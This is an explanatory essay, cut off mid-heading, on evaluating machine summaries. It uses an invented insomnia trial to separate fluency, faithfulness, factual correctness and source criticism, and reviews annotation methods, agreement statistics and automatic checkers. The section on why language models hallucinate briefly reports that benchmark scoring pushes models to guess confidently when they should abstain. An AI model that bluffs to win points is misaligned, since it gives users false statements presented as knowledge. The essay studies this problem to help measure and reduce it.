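# Evaluating Machine Summaries: Factual Accuracy and the Critical Use of Sources

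## How a summary can read well and still be wrong

Automatic summarisation is the use of a computer to condense one or more documents into a shorter text that keeps the main points. Early systems were mostly extractive, meaning that they copied important sentences from the source. Current systems are language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to produce likely text, and they write new sentences. *Trust but Verify* (Lamsiyah, Nourbakhsh and Schommer, 2025), a survey of more than 40 studies, reports that copying sentences almost guaranteed that a summary kept the facts straight, but the result often read badly. The newer summaries read well but often contain statements that the source does not support.

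People who evaluate machine summaries have to distinguish four properties. Fluency means the text is grammatical and reads naturally. Faithfulness means the source supports everything in the summary, whether or not the source is true. Factual correctness means the content of the summary is true. Source criticism means weighting a source by its reliability and the quality of its evidence. A reader can judge fluency from the summary alone, but judging the other three requires the source document, some independent knowledge of the facts, and some understanding of how evidence can mislead.

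### An invented example

The following studies are fictional. Source A is a 12-week trial of 240 adults with mild insomnia, in which a drug shortened the time to fall asleep by 9 minutes compared with placebo (95% interval 2 to 16). A language model produces this summary:

> In a 12-week trial of 240 adults with mild insomnia, people who took the drug fell asleep 19 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo. The drug helps people with insomnia.

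The three sentences read equally well, but only the first is faithful to the source. The figure of 19 minutes contradicts the source. The claim "helps people with insomnia" doesn't contradict Source A but goes beyond it. The trial enrolled only adults with mild insomnia and stopped after 12 weeks, so it provides no evidence about severe cases, teenagers or the second year of treatment.

Researchers usually call a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an addition an extrinsic one, and Lamsiyah and colleagues follow that usage. It is not quite stable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply "extrinsic" to statements that contradict the training data or external reality. Suppose the summary had explained that a placebo is a pill with no active ingredient. That is an addition, and it is true, so it counts as an extrinsic hallucination on a strict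 reading of the survey's definition and as no hallucination at all on the other. "Contradicted" and "added" are safer words. They also call for different checks, because one line of the source is enough to expose a contradiction, while an addition shows up only after someone has looked through the whole document and failed to find it. (The survey's definition of faithfulness also rules out omitting information. Taken literally that would condemn every summary ever written, so omission needs a measure of its own.)

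The interval in Source A matters for the other two properties. Nine minutes is an estimate from 240 people, and a different 240 would have given a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that captures the true value in 95% of many repeated studies. For an average, the range extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. The standard error is the standard deviation, which measures the spread among individuals, divided by the square root of the number of people. The standard error of a difference between two groups combines the standard errors of both. If Source A had 120 people in each group, an interval of 7 minutes either side implies a standard deviation of about 28 minutes, which is believable for something that varies as much as sleep.

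Source B, a study of the same drug in a single group of 60 people, reports a gain of 30 minutes, with an interval of 29.97 to 30.03. Working backwards with the same arithmetic gives a standard deviation of about 7 seconds. Nearly all of the 60 people would have had to improve by half an hour, give or take a quarter of a minute, which no sleep study could find. With the spread in Source A, the interval would have been roughly 23 to 37. Source B also has no placebo group, so it cannot separate the drug's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway.

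The summary "A study of 60 people reported a gain of 30 minutes (95% interval 29.97 to 30.03)" is fluent, faithful and factually correct, since the study did report that. But it contains no criticism of the source. Without the words "a study reported", it becomes a claim about the drug. That claim is just as faithful to Source B, but no sound evidence supports it.

The damage grows when a system combines the two sources into a synthesis, a text that draws one conclusion from several sources. The simplest statistical method of pooling weights each study by the inverse of its squared standard error. On that rule Source B would count about 54,000 times as much as Source A, and the pooled answer would be 30 minutes. (A statistician would refuse to pool a placebo comparison with a single-group gain in the first place, but that refusal is itself an act of source criticism.)

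A summary can also be good in one of these respects and bad in another. A system might rightly set Source B aside for its missing placebo group but then misreport the better trial's result as 19 minutes, which shows good source criticism and poor faithfulness. A sentence in broken English can have every number right. And a fluent, faithful, suitably critical summary of Source A can still be false, because about one in twenty properly run trials produces a 95% interval that misses the true value.

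### Why likely text is not the same as true text

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical account of why models produce fluent falsehoods, and they start from a generous assumption, that the training text contains no errors. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns the distribution of language: it comes to assign high probability to the sort of thing people write. Kalai and colleagues relate this to a yes-or-no task they call Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are valid statements from the training distribution, half are plausible errors drawn at random, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do this task after a fashion, by accepting a statement when the probability it assigns to that statement exceeds a threshold. They then prove that

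error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (Is-It-Valid error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The term δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated at the threshold. It should also be small after pretraining, since otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's fit. When both terms are small, the model's error rate will be at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges whether statements are true, so a model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will generate false ones.

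Spelling has patterns that a model can learn from examples, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to the paper, notes that large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave brackets unclosed. Birthdays have no such pattern, and the theory predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The wrong dates will read as well as the right ones, because a model can learn how dates are written even when it can't learn whose birthday falls on which date.

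A language system need not hallucinate. A program that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and later stages of training can in principle teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues think that common practice discourages abstaining because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

How far does the argument carry over to summaries? Only partly, I would say the honest answer is, for contradictions.

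The model has just received the document containing the figure of 9 minutes, so it isn't missing any knowledge. Changing the figure to 19 looks more like an error from another cause described in the same paper, a model that fits the task poorly. The paper's example is counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, counts letters reliably. Such errors should become less common as models improve. Claims that a summary adds are closer to the birthday case. Pretraining rewards a model for producing the kind of sentence that tends to come next, and a sentence like "The drug helps people with insomnia" tends to follow a positive trial.

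### The claim that models only recombine

A much stronger view holds that the problem is inherent to language models. Its best-known statement, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only forms, so a model has no access to meaning. On this view, people supply the coherence they find in a model's output themselves, through the habits they use to interpret other people.

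Bender restated the view in the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025). She replied to the objection that models produce new sentences by saying that "stochastic" already covers this, because the model parrots, "but not verbatim". She added that when the output is true, it is true by chance.

Summarisation fits this view awkwardly because the source text has a human author who meant something by it. The 2021 paper does discuss a related case, machine translation. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation system turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The output was fluent, and people who could not read the original had no way to notice the error. Someone who reads a summary instead of the source can miss errors in much the same way.

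The main reply is that a description of how a system was trained does not settle what it can do. Kalai and colleagues make a version of this argument in a passage headed "Not merely autocomplete". They point out that any probability distribution over whole texts can be expressed as a next-word predictor, so producing one word at a time matters no more, statistically, for a model than for a human speaker. It therefore doesn't follow from "it predicts words" that "it cannot evaluate evidence", though the argument doesn't show that any model does evaluate evidence.

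Training also matters. *Embers of autoregression* predicts that, because models are trained to predict the next word, the probability of a word sequence should affect their performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as reversing a list. If the same holds for summaries, a model might change an unusual finding into a more familiar one. Experiments would be needed to test this.

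### From critical thinking to a test

An experiment needs to define the critical thinking that is supposedly missing. The standard definition comes from *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990). Facione ran a panel of 46 experts for the American Philosophical Association using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer rounds of questions, see one another's anonymised arguments, and revise their views. They defined critical thinking as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, as well as an explanation of the considerations behind the judgement. They included recognising what makes a source more or less credible as part of evaluation.

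The panel also found that people who have the skills but fail to use them appropriately are unlikely to count as good critical thinkers, and that using the skills in a given field can require knowledge of that field. For example, a reader needs to know roughly how wide intervals should be to object to one of 29.97 to 30.03.

A narrower concept fits summarisation better: "epistemic vigilance", which is what Sperber and colleagues (2010) called the capacity to evaluate what other people tell us. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) takes from them a distinction between vigilance towards the source (who is speaking?) and towards the content (is the claim internally consistent?). Doubting Source B because its authors sell the drug would be vigilance towards the source, whereas doubting it because of the interval is vigilance towards the content.

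For both kinds, the experiment changes only the quality of the evidence and checks whether the output changes. In the insomnia case, Source A stays fixed. The system receives Source B once with the interval 29.97 to 30.03 and once with 23 to 37, while the 60 people, the 30 minutes and the rest of the wording stay the same. It gives a single best estimate of the drug's effect each time. Since models can answer the same question differently on different runs, the evaluator repeats both versions many times and compares the averages. If the average is lower with the impossibly narrow interval, the system gave the flawed evidence less weight, and if the averages are equal, it did not. The average could even be higher with the flawed evidence, because a narrow interval normally indicates precision.

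The believable version is included to detect systems that doubt everything. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) uses two quantities from signal detection theory to describe human vigilance. Sensitivity is how well someone tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how much doubt they apply overall. A system that distrusts every study has a strict criterion but no sensitivity, because it marks down the impossible interval and the believable one alike.

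As a further control, the evaluator shows the system only Source B and asks what is wrong with it. If the system still cannot find the flaw, it lacks the statistical knowledge. If it finds the flaw but ignores it when combining sources, it has the skill but does not use it. The Delphi panel singled out this failure, and Pradhan and Goley report it for an interval 0.06 percentage points wide in a study of 2,400 people. To test vigilance towards the source, the evaluator keeps the content fixed and changes the label. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) uses this design to compare a model's answers about two conflicting tables with and without named sources.

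Such a test could not settle whether models only recombine text. A failure would fit that claim, but it would also fit several simpler explanations. A pass would not refute the strongest form of the claim, since a defender can always say that the system picked up some pattern in the wording of good and bad studies. But *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* relies partly on experiments of this type, in which researchers altered test items to remove superficial cues and the apparent understanding disappeared. If failure in those experiments is evidence against understanding, then success across many unfamiliar flaws should be evidence for it.

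### Whether a summariser should judge at all

One could object that a summariser's job is to report what a document contains, not to judge it. Under the usual definition of faithfulness, the source must support every statement in the summary, so a strict checker would mark "this interval is far too narrow to be real" as a hallucination. A system that edits its sources according to its own view of the evidence could also do harm, particularly when that view is wrong and the reader never sees the original.

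The right standard depends on what the user asked for. Someone who asks for a summary of Source B wants to know what its authors reported, so the sentence with the interval of 29.97 to 30.03 is acceptable if it attributes the figure to the study. If the user supplies both papers and asks whether the drug works, they want a judgement, and an answer that repeats the 30 minutes at face value fails them, even if it repeats the figure accurately. Many real requests fall between these two, and a summary can then report the figure as the authors gave it and add a separate remark that the interval is implausible. To credit that answer, an evaluator has to state the request in the test and score remarks about a source separately from claims attributed to it.

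## Collecting human judgements of faithfulness

To measure how often a system writes unfaithful summaries, an evaluator needs annotators, people who read each summary against its source and mark what the source does not support. Developers also need annotators' labels to test automatic checkers. Yet when *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more, it found that 101 had no human evaluation and another 17 had it only for short summaries. Of the remaining 44, only 12 reported how far their annotators agreed.

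An evaluator who collects labels has to decide who the annotators are, what they label, which errors they distinguish, how many of them see each item, and how to settle disagreements.

### An early study of news summaries

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries. Four of the summaries came from neural systems of the time and one from a BBC journalist. Three trained annotators marked any words that the article did not support. The systems' summaries mostly read well, and all three annotators agreed on an incoherent passage in only 10 to 20% of them. But all three agreed on unsupported words in 73 to 79%.

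The journalists did no better than the systems, with 77% of their summaries marked as unfaithful. This is an artefact of the dataset, which uses the introductory sentence of each article as its "summary". Journalists often put facts there that they don't repeat further down, so a strict annotator has to mark a true sentence as unfaithful. The systems' additions were mostly not true facts of this kind. In a second round, the annotators could consult Wikipedia and Google. The best system had unsupported words in 73.1% of its summaries, but only 7.8% of all its summaries had unsupported words and turned out to be true.

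Those systems predate current language models, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still disagree over definitions. Maynez and colleagues thought it acceptable for a summary to add true information that is not in the source, and noted that the field had no consensus on this.

### What to label

The simplest method is to ask annotators for one faithfulness rating of the whole summary. Krishna and colleagues compared such ratings with yes-or-no labels for each clause, averaged into a score. With clause labels, the typical spread between annotators fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points out of 100 on summaries of science fiction stories, and from 11.8 to 7.3 on summaries of biomedical articles. Part of this drop occurs because averaging many small judgements cancels out individual slips. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, but clause labels, unlike a single rating, also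 show where the errors are.

Krishna and colleagues chose clauses because the sentences in their summaries carried too much information. The insomnia summary has the same problem. Its first sentence gets the trial's length, size and patients right and the 19 minutes wrong, so an annotator working by sentence rejects all of it. The closing sentence overreaches, which leaves a score of zero. Split into claims, the summary makes seven:

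- the trial lasted 12 weeks
- it had 240 adult participants
- they had mild insomnia
- the comparison was with a placebo
- people who took the drug fell asleep sooner
- the difference was 19 minutes
- the drug helps people with insomnia

The source supports five of the seven, or 71%. A faithfulness score means little without its unit.

Annotators can also record the type of error. The best-known list of types comes from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021), which collected three labels for every sentence of 2,250 news summaries. The examples below adapt its types to the insomnia trial.

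| Error type | What is wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb | "The drug lengthened the time to fall asleep." |
| Entity | Who or what | "The placebo shortened the time to fall asleep." |
| Circumstance | Time, place, manner | "In a 12-month trial, ..." |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "Half the adults took a placebo. It shortened the time to fall asleep." |
| Discourse link | Order or cause | "The adults fell asleep sooner, so the researchers gave them the drug." |
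| Out of article | The source lacks the statement | "The drug has few side effects." |
| Grammar | Too garbled to check | "The drug asleep placebo the sooner." |

The error types are useful for diagnosis. In summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the most common errors were wrong entities and wrong pronouns, while in one-sentence BBC summaries they were additions and wrong entities. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a sentence contained an error, but only 74% agreed with the majority on its type. An evaluator who doesn't need the diagnosis can use just two labels, "contradicted" and "added", with a note explaining each mark.

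### Who labels, and how many

For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) had GPT and Claude models write 96 summaries of short stories from Reddit, and asked different groups whether each summary was consistent with its story. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged 97% of the summaries consistent. Freelancers from Upwork judged 64% consistent, and the researchers 45%.

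Crowd workers can still be useful if they are trained and monitored. Pagnoni and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk, but they trained their workers, required a score above 85% on a qualification test, and kept inserting artificial errors to check that the workers were paying attention. The majority verdict matched an expert's almost perfectly. But the summaries the workers judged came from older systems, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a misread plot twist.

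Annotators' knowledge of the subject also matters. In one pilot by the company Vectara, annotators had trouble with European sports terms. For biomedical articles, Krishna and colleagues hired freelancers who had analysed such articles before. In the insomnia case, a careful reader with no experience of trials could easily miss the overreach in the last sentence.

Studies commonly collect three labels per item so that a majority can settle a yes-or-no question. They should state their counting rule, because a stricter rule will yield fewer errors from the same labels. Maynez and colleagues counted only words that all three annotators had marked, while Subbiah and colleagues counted a sentence as unfaithful when two of three had. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a panel of five, who sorted 100 model outputs into eight kinds of behaviour without seeing a model judge's labels.

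Annotators can resolve disagreements by discussion instead of voting. The three experts in the story study initially agreed on only 46% of the labels, then talked through the rest until they agreed.

### Measuring agreement

Raw percentages flatter annotators when most claims are fine. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 claims and each marks 10 as unsupported, but only 5 of the marks coincide. They agree on those 5 claims and on the 85 that neither marked, which makes 90%. Two people marking 10 claims each at random would do nearly as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

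κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both annotators would accept a claim 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would reject it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82% and κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each annotator had accepted 50 of the 100 claims and they had still agreed on 90, κ would be 0.80. If one annotator had accepted every claim without reading it, the two would again agree on 90%, but κ would be 0.

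Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, also handles missing labels and ordered categories. It gives 0.45 on the example. A common convention calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and higher values "almost perfect". In the study by Pagnoni and colleagues, the 91% figure for whether a sentence contained an error corresponds to a kappa of 0.58, and the 74% figure for error types corresponds to 0.39.

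Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong, so a high kappa does not guarantee accurate labels. When Subbiah and colleagues switched to sentence labels by three Upwork freelancers, kappa reached 0.85, and the labels identified 35 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful. The researchers then added their own expert labels and a third method, in which GPT-4 suggested possible errors for new annotators to accept or reject. After they removed the false alarms, the count was 60. In one story, a man turns the protagonist down and his husband insults her, but the summary says one man did both. Only the annotators who had GPT-4's suggestions caught this error.

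### Why a true addition divides annotators

Some disagreements are not oversights. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, the Vectara study with the sports terms, collected summaries by ten language models on which automatic checkers tended to disagree. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists, marked suspect passages with one of three labels:

- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, so the answer may depend on whom one asks.
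- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- **Unwanted:** clearly a hallucination and not benign, because it contradicts the passage or because neither the passage nor the facts support it.

Each summary's label is the worst one given to any of its passages. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.748 on the clear cases, those labelled consistent or unwanted. It dropped to 0.679 when benign cases were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when questionable was added as a third class. These figures may overstate agreement, because the annotators first worked alone, with an alpha as low as 0, and agreement rose only after they discussed their differences.

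The treatment of the grey labels changes which model looks better. Counting only unwanted hallucinations, GPT-4o had an error rate of 39% of summaries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%, which put Claude fourth of ten. Counting all three labels, the rates were 66% and 84%, and Claude fell to joint seventh. (The benchmark contains only hard cases, so none of these is an ordinary error rate.)

Readers disagree about whether a true addition is faithful because they differ in what they already know. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article on the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan will read this as a paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket. Other readers will not find those wins in the article.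 Specialists can also fail to notice when they are relying on background knowledge. All the FaithBench annotators accepted a mention of the 2014 Booker Prize as consistent with the source passage, but Ding and colleagues point out that the passage gave only the prize's 46th year.

Their remedy is a separate category, "Out-Dependent", for sentences that follow from the document only when it is combined with outside knowledge. Annotators have to cite a reliable web page that supplies the missing fact. Of 2,044 sentences, 74% were faithful, about 15% unfaithful and 9% Out-Dependent. Counting the Out-Dependent sentences as errors would raise the reported error rate from about 15% to about 24%.

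A rule about outside knowledge won't remove all the ambiguity. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found 117 with wrong labels and 159 without a clear answer. Outside knowledge was the main problem in only a fifth of the unclear items. Missing context accounted for 38%, ambiguous wording for 30%, and numerical precision for 10%, as when a document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000.

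### Whether annotators apply the strict rule

Strictly, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but people who give a single verdict may be more forgiving. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*, using four benchmarks that give each text a single label, either faithful or unfaithful.

The benchmarks had no usable sentence labels, so the researchers used five open-weight language models as judges: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and three sizes of Qwen3. Each model scored every sentence 1 if the source supported it and 0 if not. The researchers then combined the sentence scores by taking either the minimum, a strict rule that gives 1 only if every sentence scores 1, or the mean, which gives partial credit.

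Suppose the insomnia summary kept its 19-minute figure but ended with "The drug helped these adults over 12 weeks." Its two sentences would score 0 and 1, for a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.5. A strict annotator would reject the summary, but one who accepts any summary that is at least half right would pass it. The lenient annotator would also pass the original summary, which has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.71 when scored by claim.

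The test compares how well the minimum and the mean sentence score correlate with the human label across a benchmark. With perfect judges and strict annotators, the minimum would always match the label. But a single false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 and changes the mean much less, so judge errors could be mistaken for annotator leniency. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this cannot happen while a judge's error rate per sentence stays below a threshold. They calculate the threshold as 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and find that any rate below 50% is low enough for DiverSumm and HaluEval. From 25 hand-labelled summaries per benchmark, they estimated error rates of 10 to 29%, each below its threshold.

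They also checked by hand the flagged sentences in texts labelled "faithful" where all five judges had flagged a sentence. The correlations in the table are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Texts | Correlation of minimum | Correlation of mean | Judges for which the mean fits better | Flagged sentences that proved unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
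| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

Of the 78 flagged sentences, 61 (78%) were unfaithful. One summary said Barcelona were six points clear, when the article said the manager was six games from the title. Other errors were trivial, such as a leftover invitation to click for more Manchester United news.

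The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. HaluEval, which has the largest gaps, has no human verdicts on its summaries. It assumes that the reference summaries are faithful and uses ChatGPT to write the unfaithful ones. AggreFact-Other consists largely of answers and isolated claims, and more than half of the units in the hand-labelled sample were too fragmentary to judge. On that benchmark, the maximum, which passes a text if even one sentence is supported, fitted the labels better than the mean for two of the judges. The two benchmarks with a uniform result are therefore the least suited to the question, and the signal is only partial on the two that contain summaries with human labels. Small gaps are not evidence of averaging, although a simulation by Zhang and colleagues shows that they can occur even when there is a lot of it.

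The model judges are also a questionable substitute for human sentence labels. According to the paper's main text, the confidence intervals for the judges' error rates fall below the thresholds, but in the appendix the intervals for AggreFact-CNN reach 22 to 26%, well above the 17.5% threshold. The proof also assumes that judges err equally often in both directions, but the prompt told them to reject a sentence when in doubt.

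The manual review is more convincing, though it is small and the researchers did the labelling themselves. It covered 69 texts, all chosen because the judges objected to them. On AggreFact-CNN, the judges objected to only 2% of the summaries labelled "faithful". The review shows that some summaries with this label contain real errors, but not whether annotators forgave the errors or missed them, since the label is the same either way. The story summaries suggest that annotators often miss errors.

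Labelling by sentence may only move the problem to the claims within each sentence. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets with human sentence labels, using a model to split each sentence into about five claims. The mean fitted better in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. They also checked 10 suspicious sentences in each dataset and found a real error in 4 from one and 5 from the other. In one sentence, a resolution passed "with unanimous support" when the source had only "the ayes have it".

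### Choices for a new study

The safest design is to collect labels for each claim, or for each sentence if money is short, and to compute the verdict on the summary from those labels. This applies the strict rule every time, and the same labels also give the share of supported claims. Krishna and colleagues found that labelling a random half of the clauses ranked summaries in nearly the same order as labelling all of them (a rank correlation of 0.89). This shortcut works only for averages, because a random half of the claims in a single summary could easily leave out the one that matters, such as the 19 minutes in the insomnia example.

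Annotators also need a written rule for harmless additions. The scheme of Ding and colleagues suggests a workable order of questions. The first is whether the source contradicts the claim. If it does, the claim is unsupported, even if it is true. For example, Bao and colleagues describe a passage in which water has a smell and a summary that calls it odourless. If the claim follows from the source, it is supported. If it follows only with the help of a fact that the annotator can cite, it goes into a separate category, and the evaluator reports error rates with and without that category. Any other claim is unsupported. The rule should also set how much rounding is allowed, so that annotators know whether to accept "about 10 minutes" for 9.

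For medical text, it seems wise to allow only definitions and other settled matters as outside facts. The explanation of a placebo would then go into the separate category. Without this restriction, an annotator could search for another trial and use it to justify "The drug helps people with insomnia".

Annotators of technical text should be people who read such documents professionally. Two can label independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the evaluator should report the kappa calculated before any discussion. If missed errors are the main concern, a model can suggest more, as in the story study, but only after the independent labelling is finished, because GPT-4's suggestions also led annotators to accept errors that did not exist.

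## Checking summaries automatically

Careful annotation is too slow for everyday development. Comparing ten versions of a summariser on 500 documents, for example, means checking 5,000 summaries. An automatic checker takes a source and either a summary or a single claim, and outputs a score or a verdict. Most of the methods below date from before 2025. There is little reason to choose the oldest ones now, but parts of them are reused in newer checkers.

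One case is enough to compare them. Suppose that Source A, the insomnia trial, has this abstract:

> The trial enrolled 240 adults with mild insomnia. Half took the drug and half took a placebo for 12 weeks. The drug shortened the time to fall asleep by 9 minutes compared with placebo (95% interval 2 to 16).

The sentence to check is the one with the wrong figure: "In a 12-week trial of 240 adults with mild insomnia, people who took the drug fell asleep 19 minutes sooner than people who took a placebo."

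### Counting shared words

The oldest checkers compare a summary with a reference, which is a summary that a person has written. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Its recall version is

ROUGE-n = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the summary) / (all n-grams of the reference)

Suppose the reference is the same sentence with the correct figure of 9. It has 26 words, counting "12-week" as one, and the summary contains 25 of them, so ROUGE-1 is 25/26, or 96%. The wrong figure changes two of the 25 pairs of adjacent words, so ROUGE-2 is 23/25, or 92%. A correct paraphrase, "Adults with mild insomnia who received the drug fell asleep 9 minutes faster than those on placebo," shares only 13 words and 8 pairs with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 50% and its ROUGE-2 is 32%. Ranking the two sentences by ROUGE would therefore put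 the one with the wrong figure first.

ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so a wrong digit or a missing "not" lowers the score no more than a missing "the". It also ignores the source. Later measures such as BERTScore compare vectors that represent each word in its context, rather than counting exact matches. This helps with paraphrases, but Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BERTScore can overestimate faithfulness. It would probably treat 9 and 19 as near-synonyms here, since they appear in similar contexts.

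A much cruder rule, which checks whether each number in the summary appears in the source, catches the error because 19 is missing. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar rule for names, which flags people, places and organisations that the source doesn't mention. That rule processed 55,900 documents a minute on one graphics processor. But the number check can miss errors and reject correct summaries. Had the summary said 16 minutes, the number would have passed, because 16 is the upper end of the interval. A summary that correctly put 120 people in each group would have failed, because the source says only "half".

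### Generating questions

If a summary is faithful, a question about it should have the same answer in the source. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, turned this idea into a checker, QAGS:

1. Pick ten names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers.
2. Use a language model to write about 100 questions that have these answers. Discard duplicates, very short questions and questions that a second model cannot answer from the summary, and keep the 20 most probable.
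3. Answer every question twice with the second model, once from the source and once from the summary, by copying a phrase from the text.
4. Score each pair of answers by the words they share, and average the scores.

A pair of answers scores 2 × (shared words) / (total words in both). For the insomnia sentence, one question might be "How much sooner did people who took the drug fall asleep?" The summary gives "19 minutes" and the source "9 minutes". Each answer has two words, and they share one, "minutes", so the score is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, even though the summary's figure is about twice the source's. If four of the 20 questions concern this figure and all the other answers match, the sentence scores 0.90.

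One fix is to give credit only for identical answers. When Wang and colleagues tried this on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the correlation with human judgements fell from 0.55 to 0.46. Correct answers often differ in wording, and the strict rule misses those matches. Even the lenient rule sometimes misses them. In their example about mummified birds, the article's answer to where the birds came from is "six separate catacombs" and the summary's is "ancient Egypt", which are both right but share no words.

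The overreaching sentence, "The drug helps people with insomnia", also scores well. The answer to "Whom does the drug help?" is "people with insomnia" in the summary and might be "adults with mild insomnia" in the source, which earns 0.57. Because the questions target nouns, errors in verbs can also go undetected. If a summary claimed that the drug *lengthened* the time to fall asleep, the answer to "What lengthened the time to fall asleep?" might be "the drug" for both texts.

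This method is attractive because anyone can read the questions and see where it went wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about one-sentence BBC summaries and found that about 9% were nonsense. Wrong answers were a larger problem. The model answered 32.5% of the questions wrongly from the article, but only 1.75% wrongly from the summary. Finding a fact in a whole article is harder than finding it in one sentence, and every failure to find it looks like an error in the summary. A current language model would answer far better, but the procedure still needs dozens of answers per summary. In the speed test by Laban and colleagues, question-based checkers processed 20 to 40 documents a minute.

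### Testing for entailment

One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Researchers had trained models to recognise entailment long before anyone needed to check summaries. Such a model takes two texts and outputs three probabilities: that the first entails the second, that it contradicts the second, and that it does neither.

Using such a model on a whole article and a whole summary failed at first. An early test found 52% accuracy, hardly better than a coin toss. Laban and colleagues blamed the training data, which consist mostly of single sentences. Their remedy, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and scores every pair. If E(i, j) is the probability that source sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, then

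score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E(i, j)

In words: for each summary sentence, find the source sentence that supports it best, then average. In their example, a model gave a three-sentence summary a probability of 0.91 when it received both texts whole, although nothing in the article supported the last sentence. Scored by sentence, the best matches were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.67. (Splitting matters less with a better model. When they added training data made of near-identical pairs of evidence, the simple version of SummaC did no better on sentences than on whole texts.)

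For the insomnia summary, the scores might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Source sentence | "... 19 minutes sooner ..." | "The drug helps people with insomnia." |
|---|---|---|
| The trial enrolled 240 adults ... | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Half took the drug ... | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| The drug shortened the time ... | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| **Best match** | **0.04** | **0.70** |

The mean is 0.37. As with human labels, taking the minimum instead would apply the strict rule.

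The corrected sentence might also score badly, because it combines the number of patients, the 12 weeks and the 9 minutes, and no single sentence in the abstract contains all three. If it did score badly, the first sentence's low score would not show that the check had caught the error. Laban and colleagues recognised this danger and tried comparing each summary sentence with two source sentences at a time, which worked about as well as using one, but no two sentences in this abstract contain all three details.

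A second weakness of taking the best match is that, in a source of 300 sentences, an unsupported claim has 300 chances to get a high score by accident. The trained version of SummaC therefore uses all the scores for a summary sentence. It counts how many fall into each of 50 equal ranges and combines the counts using 50 learned weights. It processed about 430 documents a minute, more than ten times as fast as the question-based checkers. Neither version distinguishes a contradiction from an addition, because both use only the entailment probability, which is low for both kinds of error.

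### Classifiers trained for the job

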